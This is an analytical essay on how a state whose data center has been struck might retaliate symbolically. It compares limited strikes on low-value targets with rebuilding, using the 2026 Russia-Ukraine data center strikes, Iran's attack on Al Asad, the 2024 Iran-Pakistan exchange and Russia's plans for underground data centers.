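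Ukrainians doubted the military explanation. The founder of MiroHost, a hosting company that lost its facility, says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) that Russia wanted to disrupt business and spread panic. Ukraine's foreign minister said Moscow was trying to cut the networks that carry air raid alerts. So Ukraine had to choose its reply without agreement on what Russia wanted.

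Ukraine retaliated against Yandex. After the first strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky said "We hit back" and presented it as a response in kind. The dates below come from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report. For the effects, Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) relays the drone maker's account of the Kaluga strike, and CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) gives the statement by VK, which owns the social network VKontakte.

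| October 2026 | Owner | Place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire and complete shutdown, no injuries |
| 9 | Yandex | Kaluga region | Several modules out of action at Yandex's largest data center |
| 11 | Yandex | Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | Balakovo, Saratov region | Hit on an AI hub still under construction |
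| 18 | VK | Near St. Petersburg | All services normal, according to VK |

Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, counts six Russian regions, one more than the table contains.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers but lost three in four days. The Sasovo data center housed two of the company's three supercomputers. The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November most services were working again, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

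Russia and Ukraine hit the same type of target but suffered different levels of harm. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in friendly European countries, which reduced its losses. Russia's policy of "digital sovereignty" requires companies to keep data at home, so it had fewer backups to rely on. A state that wants to match the scale of an attack it has suffered would have to know how the enemy's backups work, and it probably won't.

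Russia continued its attacks on the night of 19 October, a day after the strike on VK, when a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center. Russia had already hit Datagroup in September, so the timing alone can't establish that the missile was retaliation for VK. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by Russian state media of the Defense Ministry's reports, lists strikes on five data centers on six occasions during October, including two on the Ukrsibbank center in Kyiv. This count isn't comparable with the earlier figure of eight companies, which came from journalists counting damage, so we can't tell whether the pace rose or fell after Sasovo.

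The Russian strikes continued into December. The ministry said on 22 November that drones had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to Vesti.ru's *Российские "Герани" поразили серверные помещения украинского ЦОД "МКМ Телеком"*. On 2 December it announced a strike on a regional data center in Dnipro. It said it hit the site because it supplied Ukraine's forces with communications and fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026). The last Ukrainian strike with a firm date is the one on VK. The Moscow Times in mid-November mentioned only October attacks on Russian data centers, as did LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). It is unclear whether Ukraine has hit another since.

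Retaliating in kind did not protect Ukraine's data centers, even though its strikes took out a tenth of Russia's capacity. Russia's attacks are consistent with an aim of stopping a capability, or at least continuing to disrupt it. Russia reported hitting Bi-Mobile twice in nine days. It hit Datagroup while the company was still serving customers from backup sites, and it was still attacking data centers six weeks after the strike on VK. If Russia had only been answering Ukraine's strikes, we would expect it to attack less often once Ukraine did. But Russia may have struck again only because its first drones missed the servers.

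None of this shows how an attacker would respond to a peacetime reply, or to a symbolic one. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, and Russia was still bombing Ukraine's power grid. Ukraine's strikes on the data centers were also part of the wider war. Xinhua's report on Kaluga lists attacks on two missile-related institutes and a plant producing fuel components for cruise missiles. Zelensky, explaining the strike on Sasovo, promised a further response to Russian attacks on the towns of Pryluky and Kramatorsk, which had killed about 60 people. The Kremlin had no reason to think that Ukraine would stop its strikes if Russia accepted the loss of a Yandex building. A government otherwise at peace could offer to stop, so Russia's persistence is weak evidence of how an attacker would respond to that offer.

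### Dead crews and empty aircraft

Whether the attacker strikes again probably depends most on how many people the reply kills. The survey experiments showed that a death caused by an enemy hardens public opinion, and wargames suggest that officials react in a similar way. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, had teams of military officers and other security professionals work through an international crisis in which they lost either a crewed aircraft or a drone. *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports that teams that lost a drone showed more restraint, while the loss of a crewed plane made forceful retaliation more likely. Players were also more willing to send drones into danger. Using drones may therefore lead to more incidents, each of them easier to contain.

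A similar real case soon followed the games. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries that night, then called them off. He wrote that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." He had already told reporters that a crew on board would have made a big difference. The United States imposed new sanctions instead and, according to news reports, launched a cyberattack on the computers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

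Iran had noticed the same distinction. A Revolutionary Guard commander said that Iran had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane with 35 people aboard that was flying near the drone. He may have invented this restraint afterward, but he evidently thought Washington would care about it.

Six months later, a rocket attack on a base near Kirkuk in Iraq killed an American civilian contractor. Within two days, US aircraft bombed an Iranian-backed militia, killing at least 25 of its fighters. Five days after that, an American drone killed Soleimani. The contractor's death was not the only cause, since militias had been firing rockets for weeks and a crowd had stormed the US embassy compound between the two American attacks. Still, far more violence followed the contractor's death than followed the destruction of an aircraft worth over $100 million.

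The absence of deaths made restraint possible in June 2019 but did not guarantee it. Several of Trump's senior advisers wanted the strikes, and another president might have taken their advice.

After a symbolic strike, the original attacker has to decide how to respond to a loss, as the American government did in that story. If its officials think as Lin-Greenberg's players did, losing an unmanned radar gives them an excuse to stop, but the death of a radar operator makes stopping harder.

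### How far an AI cluster resembles a drone

An AI cluster is a large set of processors wired together to train or run models. The loss of the Global Hawk is a poor guide, in several ways, to how both sides would respond to a strike on one. A government might still hope for the same response, because a cluster has no crew and the fire at Sasovo hurt nobody.

Armed forces buy surveillance drones knowing they may lose some, but nobody builds a supercomputer on that assumption. A state under sanctions, such as Russia, may also be unable to replace the chips. How much the loss matters also depends on the owner's position in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have little effect on global competition, because by one estimate Russia was already three to five years behind. A state near the front might believe that the same damage had lost it the lead, which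 would give it a much stronger motive to respond.

Civilians barely noticed the loss of the Global Hawk, but the Yandex outages affected even the Russian courts, some of which reportedly had to postpone hearings. Outages can also kill. If Ukraine's foreign minister is right about the air raid alerts, a strike on an empty server room could kill people in a distant town by leaving them without warning of the next missile.

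Location also affects whether the attacker strikes again. Iran shot down the Global Hawk near its own coast, thousands of miles from the United States. A data center, by contrast, is on its owner's soil and often close to people. The Datagroup and Cosmonova sites that Russia hit in September were in Kyiv office buildings, which would have been full if the attack had come during working hours.

The argument that only machines were lost is most persuasive where spare capacity exists. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf restarted in other regions from backups or copied data, and Datagroup kept serving its clients after losing an entire site. The argument is weakest for a frontier cluster full of chips that nobody will sell to the owner again. A struck state considering burning the attacker's own cluster in reply should therefore not assume that choosing an empty building will prevent another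 strike.

### Damage and location

A target's price is a poor guide to how much its loss will alarm the attacker. An air defense radar costs far less than an AI campus, but an attacker that has just lost one may wonder whether bombers are coming through the gap, and it might then strike first. This is a problem because a lone radar is also one of the legally safer targets. The struck state can reduce the alarm by choosing a radar whose neighbors cover the same sky, or a storage site far from any likely route of attack.

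Borders are among the conspicuous limits Schelling had in mind. During the Korean War, American bombers generally stayed south of the Yalu River, although Chinese aircraft were flying from bases on the other side. A strike on the attacker's homeland crosses the clearest border. If the attacker hit a data center, the struck state can truthfully say that the attacker struck a homeland first. But the attacker's public will see that its own country has been hit and may demand retaliation, as the struck state's public did after the first attack.

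Hitting a ship or an outpost abroad avoids that but has drawbacks. A strike on a base in a third country may bring in the host government, which has its own public to satisfy. At sea, people outside the two navies may not see what happened, so each government can describe the damage as it likes. This helps if both want to stop, but it is less useful to a government that needs to show its public pictures of the strike.

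### Warnings and admissions

A warning gives people time to leave, which reduces the chance of deaths, and deaths do the most to provoke another strike. It is also evidence that the retaliating state does not intend serious harm, because a state that did would be unlikely to give up surprise. But a warning also gives the attacker time to move its air defenses, shoot down the missile and humiliate the sender, or strike before the retaliation arrives. A vague message sent through an intermediary an hour or two ahead carries less of this risk than a public announcement the day before, but it may be too vague to get everyone out.

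The worst outcome is a warning that fails to prevent deaths. If the retaliating state promised that nobody would die, but a guard stayed at his post and was killed, the attacker may suspect a trick and will be less inclined to believe the next message.

Publicly admitting to retaliation has opposite effects at home and abroad. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals often keep military acts secret to stop a conflict from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones in planes with Chinese and North Korean markings. The US government knew but said nothing, because an angry American public might have demanded a wider war. An attacker can likewise ignore deniable retaliation without losing face.

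However, a secret reply is not symbolic retaliation, and secrecy may not even reduce the risk. The cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's study were more likely to escalate after deniable attacks, though they did so less forcefully. Carson's cases suggest that silence works when both governments want to avoid a larger war. The cadets had no such understanding with an opponent and only had to respond to an attack.

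A government can also leave the details of a strike to someone else. Fire Point, the company that makes the drones, claimed the Kaluga strike in a Telegram post. The day before, Zelensky had declined to give reporters all the details about Sasovo. This made little difference in an open war, because Moscow knew who had sent the drones. In a peacetime crisis, it might let the attacker's leaders pretend for a few days that they were unsure who had struck back, and that could give tempers time to cool.

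### Whether the reply looks final

Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out against someone who complies. "One more step and I shoot" stops nobody who expects to be shot anyway. Likewise, an attacker that expects more retaliation whatever it does has no reason to let a retaliatory strike go unanswered, and it may prefer to strike before the next one arrives. After Iran's missile attack of January 2020, its foreign minister wrote that Iran had "concluded" its measures, and both sides de-escalated. Zelensky did not say in October 2026 that Ukraine's retaliation was over, and Ukrainian drones hit Kaluga the next day.

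A state can say its retaliation has "concluded" whether or not it has, so the attacker will also look at what the state's forces are doing. The attacker has more reason to believe the statement if bombers are returning to their hangars, and less if reservists are still reporting for duty, even if the government called them up only as a precaution. A single act is also easier to recognize as the end than a series. If a government expels diplomats on Monday, announces sanctions on Thursday and fires a missile the following week, each step may be mild, but the attacker sees a growing campaign. Taking all three steps on the same day would be safer.

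Domestic politics discourages leaders from saying that the matter is over, because rivals can then ask why. A leader is tempted to promise instead that the country will respond further at a time of its choosing. This sounds firm at home, but the attacker's generals have to plan for that response, so they will keep their forces on alert and their target lists up to date.

Some replies, such as building a new data center, cannot look final. Construction takes years, and an attacker that wanted the old center stopped will have new reason to act when the foundations are laid, when the chips arrive and when a minister opens the building.

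## Striking a low-value target abroad

Striking a low-value target abroad is the only symbolic reply that uses force. The attacked state fires a live weapon at something the attacker owns or shelters. It picks a target whose loss will do the attacker little harm, and hopes that the attacker's leaders will see this and not respond. People at home still see an explosion. A missile strike can be over within minutes, and the government can then say that it has finished retaliating.

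Most of the recent evidence comes from Iran. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* reports that until June 2025, Iran's leaders felt they had to answer attacks, partly because of domestic opinion, but usually warned Washington beforehand so that it could move people out of the way. Iran's government controls the country's broadcasters and arms militias that can keep fighting unofficially. An elected government that has neither may find it harder to win public support for the same kind of strike.

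### Designing a limited strike

A government planning such a strike must decide whose territory to hit, what to target there, what time of day to strike, how much warning to give and what to claim afterward.

A retaliatory strike can hit the attacker's own territory, a third country where the attacker has forces, or a target at sea. Striking the attacker's homeland is the most provocative option, which makes bases in third countries tempting to planners, but the missiles then land among people who may have had no part in the conflict.

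The target should be both unoccupied and of little value, because a strike that kills nobody can still do serious damage. The drones and cruise missiles that hit Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 killed nobody, and the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation* argues that Iran planned it that way. Iran's supreme leader reportedly approved the attack only on condition that no civilians or Americans died. Yet the strike halved Saudi oil production for several weeks. A server hall also has few staff and many people who depend on it, so a government could burn one down without hurting anybody and still do far too much damage for the retaliation to count as symbolic.

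The right hour depends on the object. Offices and building sites are quiet at night, whereas barracks and houses are full of people asleep.

A government that warns of the strike has to choose whom to tell, how early and in how much detail. It can contact the attacker directly or go through the country where the target is, and it can name the site or only the kind of site. It can also keep the salvo small enough for air defenses to handle, which gives some protection to anyone who didn't get the warning.

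After the strike, the retaliating state has to say what it hit and whether it plans to strike again. It can't easily give its own public the account of heavy damage they would like and also tell the original attacker that the damage was slight, because both follow the same news.

### Al Asad air base, January 2020

After an American drone killed Soleimani in Baghdad, Iran's leaders publicly promised revenge. According to the United States Institute of Peace, the secretary of Iran's security council said the council had discussed 13 "revenge scenarios" and that even the weakest could be a historic nightmare for the Americans.

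About 2,000 US troops were at Al Asad, an air base in western Iraq. CBS News' *Who would live and who would die* reports that they expected a volley of small rockets, with warheads of 60 pounds at most. Instead Iran began preparing ballistic missiles with warheads of more than 1,000 pounds. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, planned to fly out half the troops and nearly all the aircraft. To keep Iran from adjusting its plans, he waited until the Iranians had downloaded their last commercial satellite pictures of the day. About 1,000 people remained at the base after the evacuation.

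Iran warned Iraq's prime minister that a reply was coming. Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base* (2020) reports that Iran promised to hit only places where US troops were, without saying which. *When Iran Attacks*, a CSIS analysis, puts the warning about 90 minutes before the strike, or around midnight. But the forces at Al Asad had flown out or gone into bunkers by 11 p.m., according to the Washington Examiner's *US troops at base knew Iranian attack was imminent*. If both times are right, American intelligence did more to clear the base than Iran's warning did. Trump later claimed that Iran had contacted him too.

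Iran fired 16 missiles, the first of which landed at 1:34 a.m., and 11 hit Al Asad over 80 minutes. One salvo exploded 30 yards from a sergeant who had stayed at his post in a guard tower, but nobody died. In the Pentagon's *Chairman*, an account of the briefing that followed, the defense secretary lists damage to tents, taxiways, parking lots and a helicopter, but nothing he would call major.

Iran's intention is still in dispute. General Mark Milley, then the top US officer, judged from where the missiles fell that Iran had meant to kill people. Crisis Group reports that the commander of Iran's missile force denied this and said the main aim was to destroy the base's command center. Al Asad was not a low-value target under either account, because a command center matters to any army and about 1,000 people were still on the base. Iran attacked something valuable, and the result was nearly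 symbolic in large part because of what the people under attack did.

The two governments then gave their publics conflicting accounts. Iranian television announced that the missiles had killed 80 "American terrorists". Trump posted "All is well!" and said the next morning that the United States had suffered no casualties. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif, writing in English, said that Iran did not want escalation or war. Each government gave its own people a reason to be satisfied, and neither tried very hard to correct the other. In his speech, reproduced in full in USIP's *Iran Attack*, Trump said that Iran "appears to be standing down", promised new sanctions, offered to work with Iran against the Islamic State group, and announced no strike.

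The initial figure of no casualties changed on 16 January, when the US military said that the attack had injured 11 troops. The count reached 34 on 24 January, 50 four days later and 109 on 11 February, nearly all of them traumatic brain injuries from the blasts. Garamone (2020), in *Joint Staff doctor explains TBI diagnosis procedures*, gives 110 and quotes the military's explanation that doctors cannot diagnose such injuries quickly. By then the crisis had passed. If the missiles had caused 110 visible wounds, Trump would have had to make his speech with that number in the headlines, and he might not have made the same one.

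CSIS judged that the strike met the demand for revenge from parts of the Iranian public and regime, though Iran's supreme leader called such military action "not sufficient". Three days later, the government lost much of whatever it had gained at home when it admitted that its own air defenses had shot down the Ukrainian airliner, and angry crowds gathered in Tehran.

The conflict continued after the open exchange ended. The Washington Institute describes a covert Iranian campaign to kill former US officials involved in Soleimani's death, including Trump. Iranian-backed militias in Iraq also stepped up bomb attacks on supply convoys that Iraqi contractors drove for the US military. The Institute calls this "performative resistance", because the militias could claim to be fighting Americans while mostly endangering Iraqis.

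In June 2025, Iran warned Qatar and the United States before firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid air base, which most of the planes there had already left. Iran fired one missile for each bomb that American aircraft had dropped on its nuclear sites. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged the attack largely symbolic. Five hours after the attack, Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

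### Pakistan's answer to Iran, January 2024

On 16 January 2024 Iran struck what it called the headquarters of Jaish al-Adl, an armed group from its Baluch minority, inside Pakistan. The Baluch live on both sides of the border, and each government had long accused the other of sheltering Baluch insurgents. Relations were still fairly good. Chatham House's *Iran–Pakistan tensions* (2024) notes that Pakistan's caretaker prime minister had met Iran's foreign minister hours earlier, and that the two navies had exercised together the same day. Pakistan said the strike killed two children and injured three women, according to Arab News' *Pakistan conducts coordinated military strikes against ‘terrorist hideouts’ in Iran*.

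Pakistan recalled its ambassador from Tehran and barred Iran's from returning. Two days after the attack, it bombed what it called hideouts in southeastern Iran. It was targeting members of the Balochistan Liberation Army and the Baloch Liberation Front, which fight the Pakistani state, not the Iranian one. An Iranian provincial official said that at least nine people died, and had earlier listed three women and four children among the dead, none of them Iranian citizens. Rudaw (2024), a Kurdish news outlet, reported both counts. *President Dr Arif Alvi's statement on Pakistan's strikes in Iran's Siestan-o-Baluchistan province* (2024), issued by Pakistan's presidency, praised the armed forces for avoiding civilian casualties.

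Both governments worded their statements carefully. In announcing the operation, Pakistan's Foreign Ministry (2024) called Iran "a brotherly country", professed full respect for its sovereignty and cited intelligence that the militants were about to launch large attacks. The announcement does not mention that Iran had bombed Pakistan two days before, but the timing made the connection clear to every Pakistani who read the news. Iran's Foreign Ministry, in *The Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2024), condemned an attack on "non-Iranian villagers" and then immediately praised the brotherhood of the two governments.

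Pakistan's National Security Committee soon spoke of "minor irritants" (The Diplomat (2024)). On 22 January Iran and Pakistan agreed to send their ambassadors back. By 26 January, ten days after Iran's first strike, Pakistan's ambassador was in Tehran and wrote that it was time to "turn a new leaf" (China Daily (2024)). Around then gunmen killed nine Pakistani laborers on the Iranian side of the border, according to IISS's *The tit-for-tat conflict between Iran and Pakistan*. Iran's foreign minister still visited Islamabad on 29 January.

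Pakistan also gained at home. Its military had lost popularity after the fall of Prime Minister Imran Khan in 2022, and Chatham House thinks the retaliation helped restore its image. The crisis came during an election campaign, which the University of Maryland's *Iran's Aerial Strikes* treats as part of the context for Pakistan's "measured response". Neither country was eager for further conflict, as Iran was busy on several other fronts and Pakistan's economy was in serious trouble.

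Pakistan's strike on Iran was a borderline case of symbolic retaliation. Pakistan hit the same type of target that Iran had hit and killed more people, which looks like a reply in kind. But the target was low-value because Iran lost nothing of its own. Deaths usually make an attacker more likely to strike again, but the dead were not Iranian, so Tehran could treat them as somebody else's loss. Few states that lose a data center will have that option. Pakistan had it because some of its own enemies happened to be living in Iran.

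### The house in Erbil

The night before it bombed Pakistan, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Erbil, the capital of Iraq's Kurdistan Region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck a main espionage center of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Iran Targets Alleged Israeli “Spy Centers” in Iraq*. Three weeks earlier, a strike near Damascus that Iran blamed on Israel had killed a senior Guards commander. Hitting a supposed Israeli outpost in Iraq let Iran retaliate against Israel without firing at Israeli territory.

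At least five of the missiles hit the home of Peshraw Dizayee, a well-known Kurdish businessman, killing him and his 11-month-old daughter (Rudaw). Human Rights Watch (2024) counts four civilian deaths. Iraq's national security adviser inspected the house and said he found no evidence that Mossad had used it. Iranian media continued to call Dizayee an Israeli collaborator, and Iran's ambassador to Iraq said the strike was self-defense against Israel. The Kurdish authorities called the ambassador's claim entirely unfounded (964media's *KRG Ministry rejects Iranian ambassador’s claims linking Erbil strike to Israel*).

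Iran planned nearly every part of the strike badly. It hit a family home at night, when families are usually inside, in a country that had done nothing to Iran. The claim about spies may have satisfied some Iranians, but people who could visit the house did not believe it. If Iran's intelligence was honestly mistaken, choosing a target like an empty depot would still have protected Iran from the consequences of the error, because nobody would have been killed.

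After Iran struck Erbil, Iraq's main responses were to recall its ambassador, cancel a meeting between its prime minister and Iran's foreign minister, and file a complaint with the UN Security Council (Iraq's Foreign Ministry, *Iraq Files a Complaint Against Iran at UN Security Council*, 2024). It did not retaliate militarily. When Iran carried out a similar strike on Pakistan the same week, Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large air force, bombed Iran in return. The low military risk to Iran in Erbil therefore owed more to Iraq's weakness than to a wise choice of target, and a government that copied the strike against a stronger host could face military retaliation.

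### What a state that has lost a data center could hit

The UAE faced this choice in 2026, during a much larger bombardment. Small Wars Journal describes its conduct as restraint backed by active defense. The UAE shot down incoming weapons and stayed out of the wider offensive, though press reports suggest it may have carried out some limited retaliation. If it did retaliate, it did so without openly joining the war, and strikes that a government keeps quiet about do little to satisfy its public.

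A government in a calmer setting that wants a strike everyone can see might consider an empty or unfinished server hall, an unmanned military outpost, or an uncrewed vessel or drone. No case closely matches any of these, so the ratings below are judgments based on evidence from related cases.

| Target | Domestic appeal | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or unfinished server hall | High, because anyone can see the link to the attack | High, especially if the attacker is racing to build AI |
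| Unmanned military outpost | Medium, because few people know the place or why it matters | Medium, and higher if the loss opens a gap in air defenses |
| Uncrewed vessel or drone | Low to medium, depending on the pictures and the price | Low, because nobody dies and no territory is hit |

Striking an empty or unfinished server hall in return for an attack on one's own is easy to explain to the public, but it is also the option most likely to go beyond symbolism. The original attacker can't be sure that the retaliating state knew the hall was empty, and may suspect that it was aiming for the servers. An unfinished hall contains no customers' data, but it is part of the attacker's future computing capacity. If the attacker first struck because it feared falling behind in AI, it cannot dismiss that loss. Building sites also have workers and guards on them. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data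 centers included one on an AI hub still under construction, though this was part of a full-scale war and involved no attempt at restraint.

The legal position is poor too, since an empty civilian hall is no more a military objective than an empty warehouse.

An outpost with no crew, such as a remote sensor or relay station, is easier to justify as a military target. Its main drawback is that few people at home would know what it was. The government would have to publish pictures and explain the outpost's purpose, and the more important it made the outpost sound, the less the strike would look like a gesture to the attacker. An attacker that doesn't fire back may still be responding in a way that takes longer to notice. The Washington Institute describes an example from October 2024, when Israel destroyed radars that guided air defense missiles around Tehran and near Abadan. The loss was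 serious, and a senior Iranian commander had promised months earlier to answer any attack. Iran held off because Israeli aircraft could now fly over its territory with little to stop them, and it increased its production of highly enriched uranium instead.

Uncrewed machines are the least risky targets. Destroying a drone kills no one for the attacker's public to mourn, and the United States did not bomb Iran for shooting down the Global Hawk. But more than six months later, in his speech after Iran's strike on Al Asad, Trump listed two downed American drones among Iran's offenses, along with seized ships and the attack on Saudi Arabia. A government can choose not to respond to such a loss and still cite it later as a reason to act.

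Attacks at sea also leave some room for restraint. ABC News' *Trump appears to have dropped his tit-for-tat approach to Iran attacks* (2026) reports that weeks of strikes on commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz drew no American reply, although Trump had threatened to hit back much harder. An attacker might take the loss of its own naval vessel more seriously than strikes on merchant ships, even if nobody was aboard.

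The harder problem with striking a drone or a small vessel is convincing the public at home that it counts as retaliation. By 10 March, according to the Stimson Center, a US think tank, Iran had sent more than 1,400 drones at the UAE. Shooting down one more would have looked like ordinary air defense. In peacetime the same act might stand out, provided the machine is large, expensive and recognizably the attacker's, and the government has footage of the strike. The government would also have to wait for such a machine to come within reach, and public anger may fade before then.

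For a government that cares most about avoiding another attack, the drone or vessel is the best of these targets. If the public would not accept that as a response, an isolated military outpost is the next best choice. The server hall has the most obvious appeal, but I expect few advisers who had studied the risks would recommend it.

### Objections

A strike meant to be harmless depends much less on luck if nobody works at the target. At Al Asad, Iran relied on an enemy general to move his people at the right moment. McKenzie estimated that without the evacuation the missiles would have killed or wounded 100 to 150 Americans and destroyed 20 to 30 aircraft, and he expected the United States to retaliate if Americans died. At an empty site, nobody has to receive a message, believe it and reach a bunker in time. Some risk remains, because missiles stray and guards may be present where planners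 expect none, so a government that could not accept the consequences of a few deaths should choose a reply that doesn't involve explosives.

Hard-liners may also mock a strike that hurts nobody. Iranian television dealt with this in 2020 by falsely reporting that 80 Americans had died. Such a lie is risky even for a government with obedient broadcasters, because an enemy leader who hears it may feel pressure to respond. Where the press is free, journalists with satellite pictures would expose it within days. Pakistan did better by giving a real operation a bold code name and claiming it was precise. But Pakistan had just bombed armed militants, and a government that has destroyed a sensor mast will have less to boast about.

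A strike on the attacker's forces in a third country gives that country a grievance of its own. After the Al Asad strike, Iraq's president said his country must not become a battleground for others. The Gulf states fared worse in 2026. Iran hit them even though their leaders had urged Washington not to attack Iran and insisted that nobody use their territory to do so. A small state that hosts foreign bases will remember this when a neighbor's "limited" missile lands on its soil. The struck state can avoid the problem by hitting targets at sea or on the attacker's own territory, but striking the attacker's territory raises the risk of escalation that a strike abroad was meant to lower. Asking the host for permission would be honest, but the host would almost certainly refuse.

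Some analysts think that mild replies invite worse attacks. The Stimson Center argues that Iran signaled restraint by announcing its April 2024 attack on Israel in advance, and that this caution "was not rewarded", because the United States and Israel struck again. Iran then concluded that only harm too great to ignore would deter them. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) also says that some observers took Iran's earlier restraint for hesitation or weakness, but argues that Iran was preserving its options and studying its enemies' missile defenses.

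The April 2024 attack is a weak example, however. Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles that night, and the Washington Institute sees no reason to think it meant them as a gesture, since a few dozen would have made an impressive show. If that is right, Israel learned that it could stop a heavy attack, which is a different lesson. Iran's nuclear program was also a motive for the later strikes on Iran, and no Iranian reply could have removed that motive. A symbolic strike is a poor deterrent, so a government that needs deterrence has to rely on something else, such as air defenses or forces that it visibly holds back.

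Repeated strikes are a more serious worry. After a ceasefire in April 2026, American and Iranian forces kept trading limited strikes. Xinhua's *U.S.-Iran escalation signals war dilemma, adds uncertainty* (2026) reports that experts read a round in June mostly as signals, with neither side keen to return to full-scale war. War on the Rocks' *Fraying Deals and Rising Strikes* (2026) judges that by 9 July the two countries' three-week-old memorandum of understanding was breaking down. Ten days later, Iranian authorities reported American attacks on 95 locations in 12 cities of a single province. The stalled negotiations probably contributed more to this escalation than any one strike, but months of signals had not prevented it, and each strike gave the other side something to retaliate for.

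The last difficulty is that the legal case for self-defense is weak if the attack on the data center is over, as it may long have been by the time a government has chosen a target, sent a warning and waited for the right hour. After Al Asad, Zarif cited Article 51 of the UN Charter and said that Iran had hit the base from which the Americans launched their attack. But his assurance that Iran's measures had "concluded" was hard to reconcile with a continuing danger. A struck state has a much stronger legal claim if it has good evidence that more missiles are coming, but the natural target is then whatever will launch them, which the attacker will value far more than an empty hall or a lone drone.

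Pakistan avoided describing its strike as an armed reprisal by citing a threat from militants and leaving Iran's attack out of its announcement. A state that has lost a data center would struggle to do the same, because its public has to hear that the strike was a response to that loss, and a minister who said so would be describing an armed reprisal.

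## Announcing that the site will be rebuilt

A government that does not want to fire at anyone can promise to rebuild what it lost. The promise counts as symbolic retaliation if officials present it as their answer to the attack. The government can restore the site as it was, rebuild it behind concrete or underground, or build a replacement elsewhere. Restoring it is usually fastest because the land, power lines and fiber cables are already there, but the attacker knows where it is. Fortifying the site takes longer and costs more. Moving can put the servers beyond the range of the attacker's drones, though some people at home will see the move as running away.

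All of these are lawful and hurt nobody, but an attacker that wanted to stop a capability may attack the new building too.

### Appeal at home

Rebuilding restores the service people lost, which a retaliatory strike cannot do. It also gives the government more publicity. A strike is news for a day or two, but a minister can go on television and mention the attack when unveiling the plans, laying the first stone, receiving the first servers and opening the building.

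The survey experiments on retaliation did not offer respondents the option of announcing that the site would be rebuilt, so the evidence comes from leaders who have used it. On 8 October 2022 a truck bomb brought down part of the road bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Less than two months later, President Vladimir Putin drove across the repaired roadway for the cameras. In New York, officials laid the cornerstone of a new tower at the World Trade Center site on 4 July 2004, less than three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the police objected that the design was vulnerable to truck bombs, the architects redrew it, and the tower did not open until November 2014.

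Both governments had also used a great deal of force. Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities two days after the bridge bombing, and the United States invaded Afghanistan. So these cases show that leaders value rebuilding as a symbol, but they provide little evidence about whether the public would accept it in place of a strike.

Announcing a rebuild is probably least effective with people who want the attacker to suffer. A government can tell them that the attack will have failed if the site comes back bigger. That argument is strongest when the attacker wanted to end a program, but that is also when the attacker is most likely to strike again.

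### Russia's plans before and after the strikes

Russia has produced more plans of this kind than any other state that has lost data centers. Not all of them appear to be responses to Ukraine's drones, since the oldest dates from a year before Ukraine hit Yandex.

| Date | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Putin asks the government to study coal-fired power for data centers in coal regions | Using coal that is costly to transport, and creating local jobs |
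| 8–18 October 2026 | Ukraine strikes Yandex, Sberbank and VK | |
| 14 October | An executive at Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, calls for a "doomsday" data center | Keeping backups from which firms can restore services |
| 15 October | The governor of Kemerovo proposes putting data centers in old coal pits | Low cost, cooling and protection |
| 25 October | Kommersant, a business daily, reports new guidance from the Digital Development Ministry | Protection from drones and other aerial threats |
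| 2 November | The newspaper Vedomosti reports that Rostelecom plans underground data centers | Protection from "external threats" |
| 24 November | The Kremlin publishes an order for a construction program in coal regions | None in the order's wording |
| 26 November | Putin calls for public-private partnerships to build data centers quickly | The needs of AI |

The first step was part of an effort to rescue a struggling industry. Interfax's *Putin asks govt to monitor coal industry situation, fine-tune support instruments* (2025) lists loan restructuring, tax deferrals and freight subsidies for coal companies facing falling prices. Data centers would give these companies a new customer. According to TASS's *Russia may use coal generation to power data centers*, Putin spoke of "locked" resources, meaning fuel so hard to move that it makes more sense to burn it where it is mined.

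The October 2026 guidance, by contrast, is plainly about the strikes. An industry task force under the ministry sorted important data centers into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). Damage to a K1 site would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 sites support important systems in a region or an industry, and K3 sites matter mainly to the company that owns them. The guidance says builders should put new K1 sites underground or in bunkers. It says operators of existing sites should make them harder to see from the air and surround them with layers of defense. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) says these defenses would include electronic warfare equipment.

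Some operators had already begun hanging anti-drone nets. By 26 October, Ukraine had followed its attack on VK with drone attacks on Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region, which The Insider then called the latest of the strikes. The Insider also reports that the protective measures could raise the price customers pay for data center services by as much as 10%.

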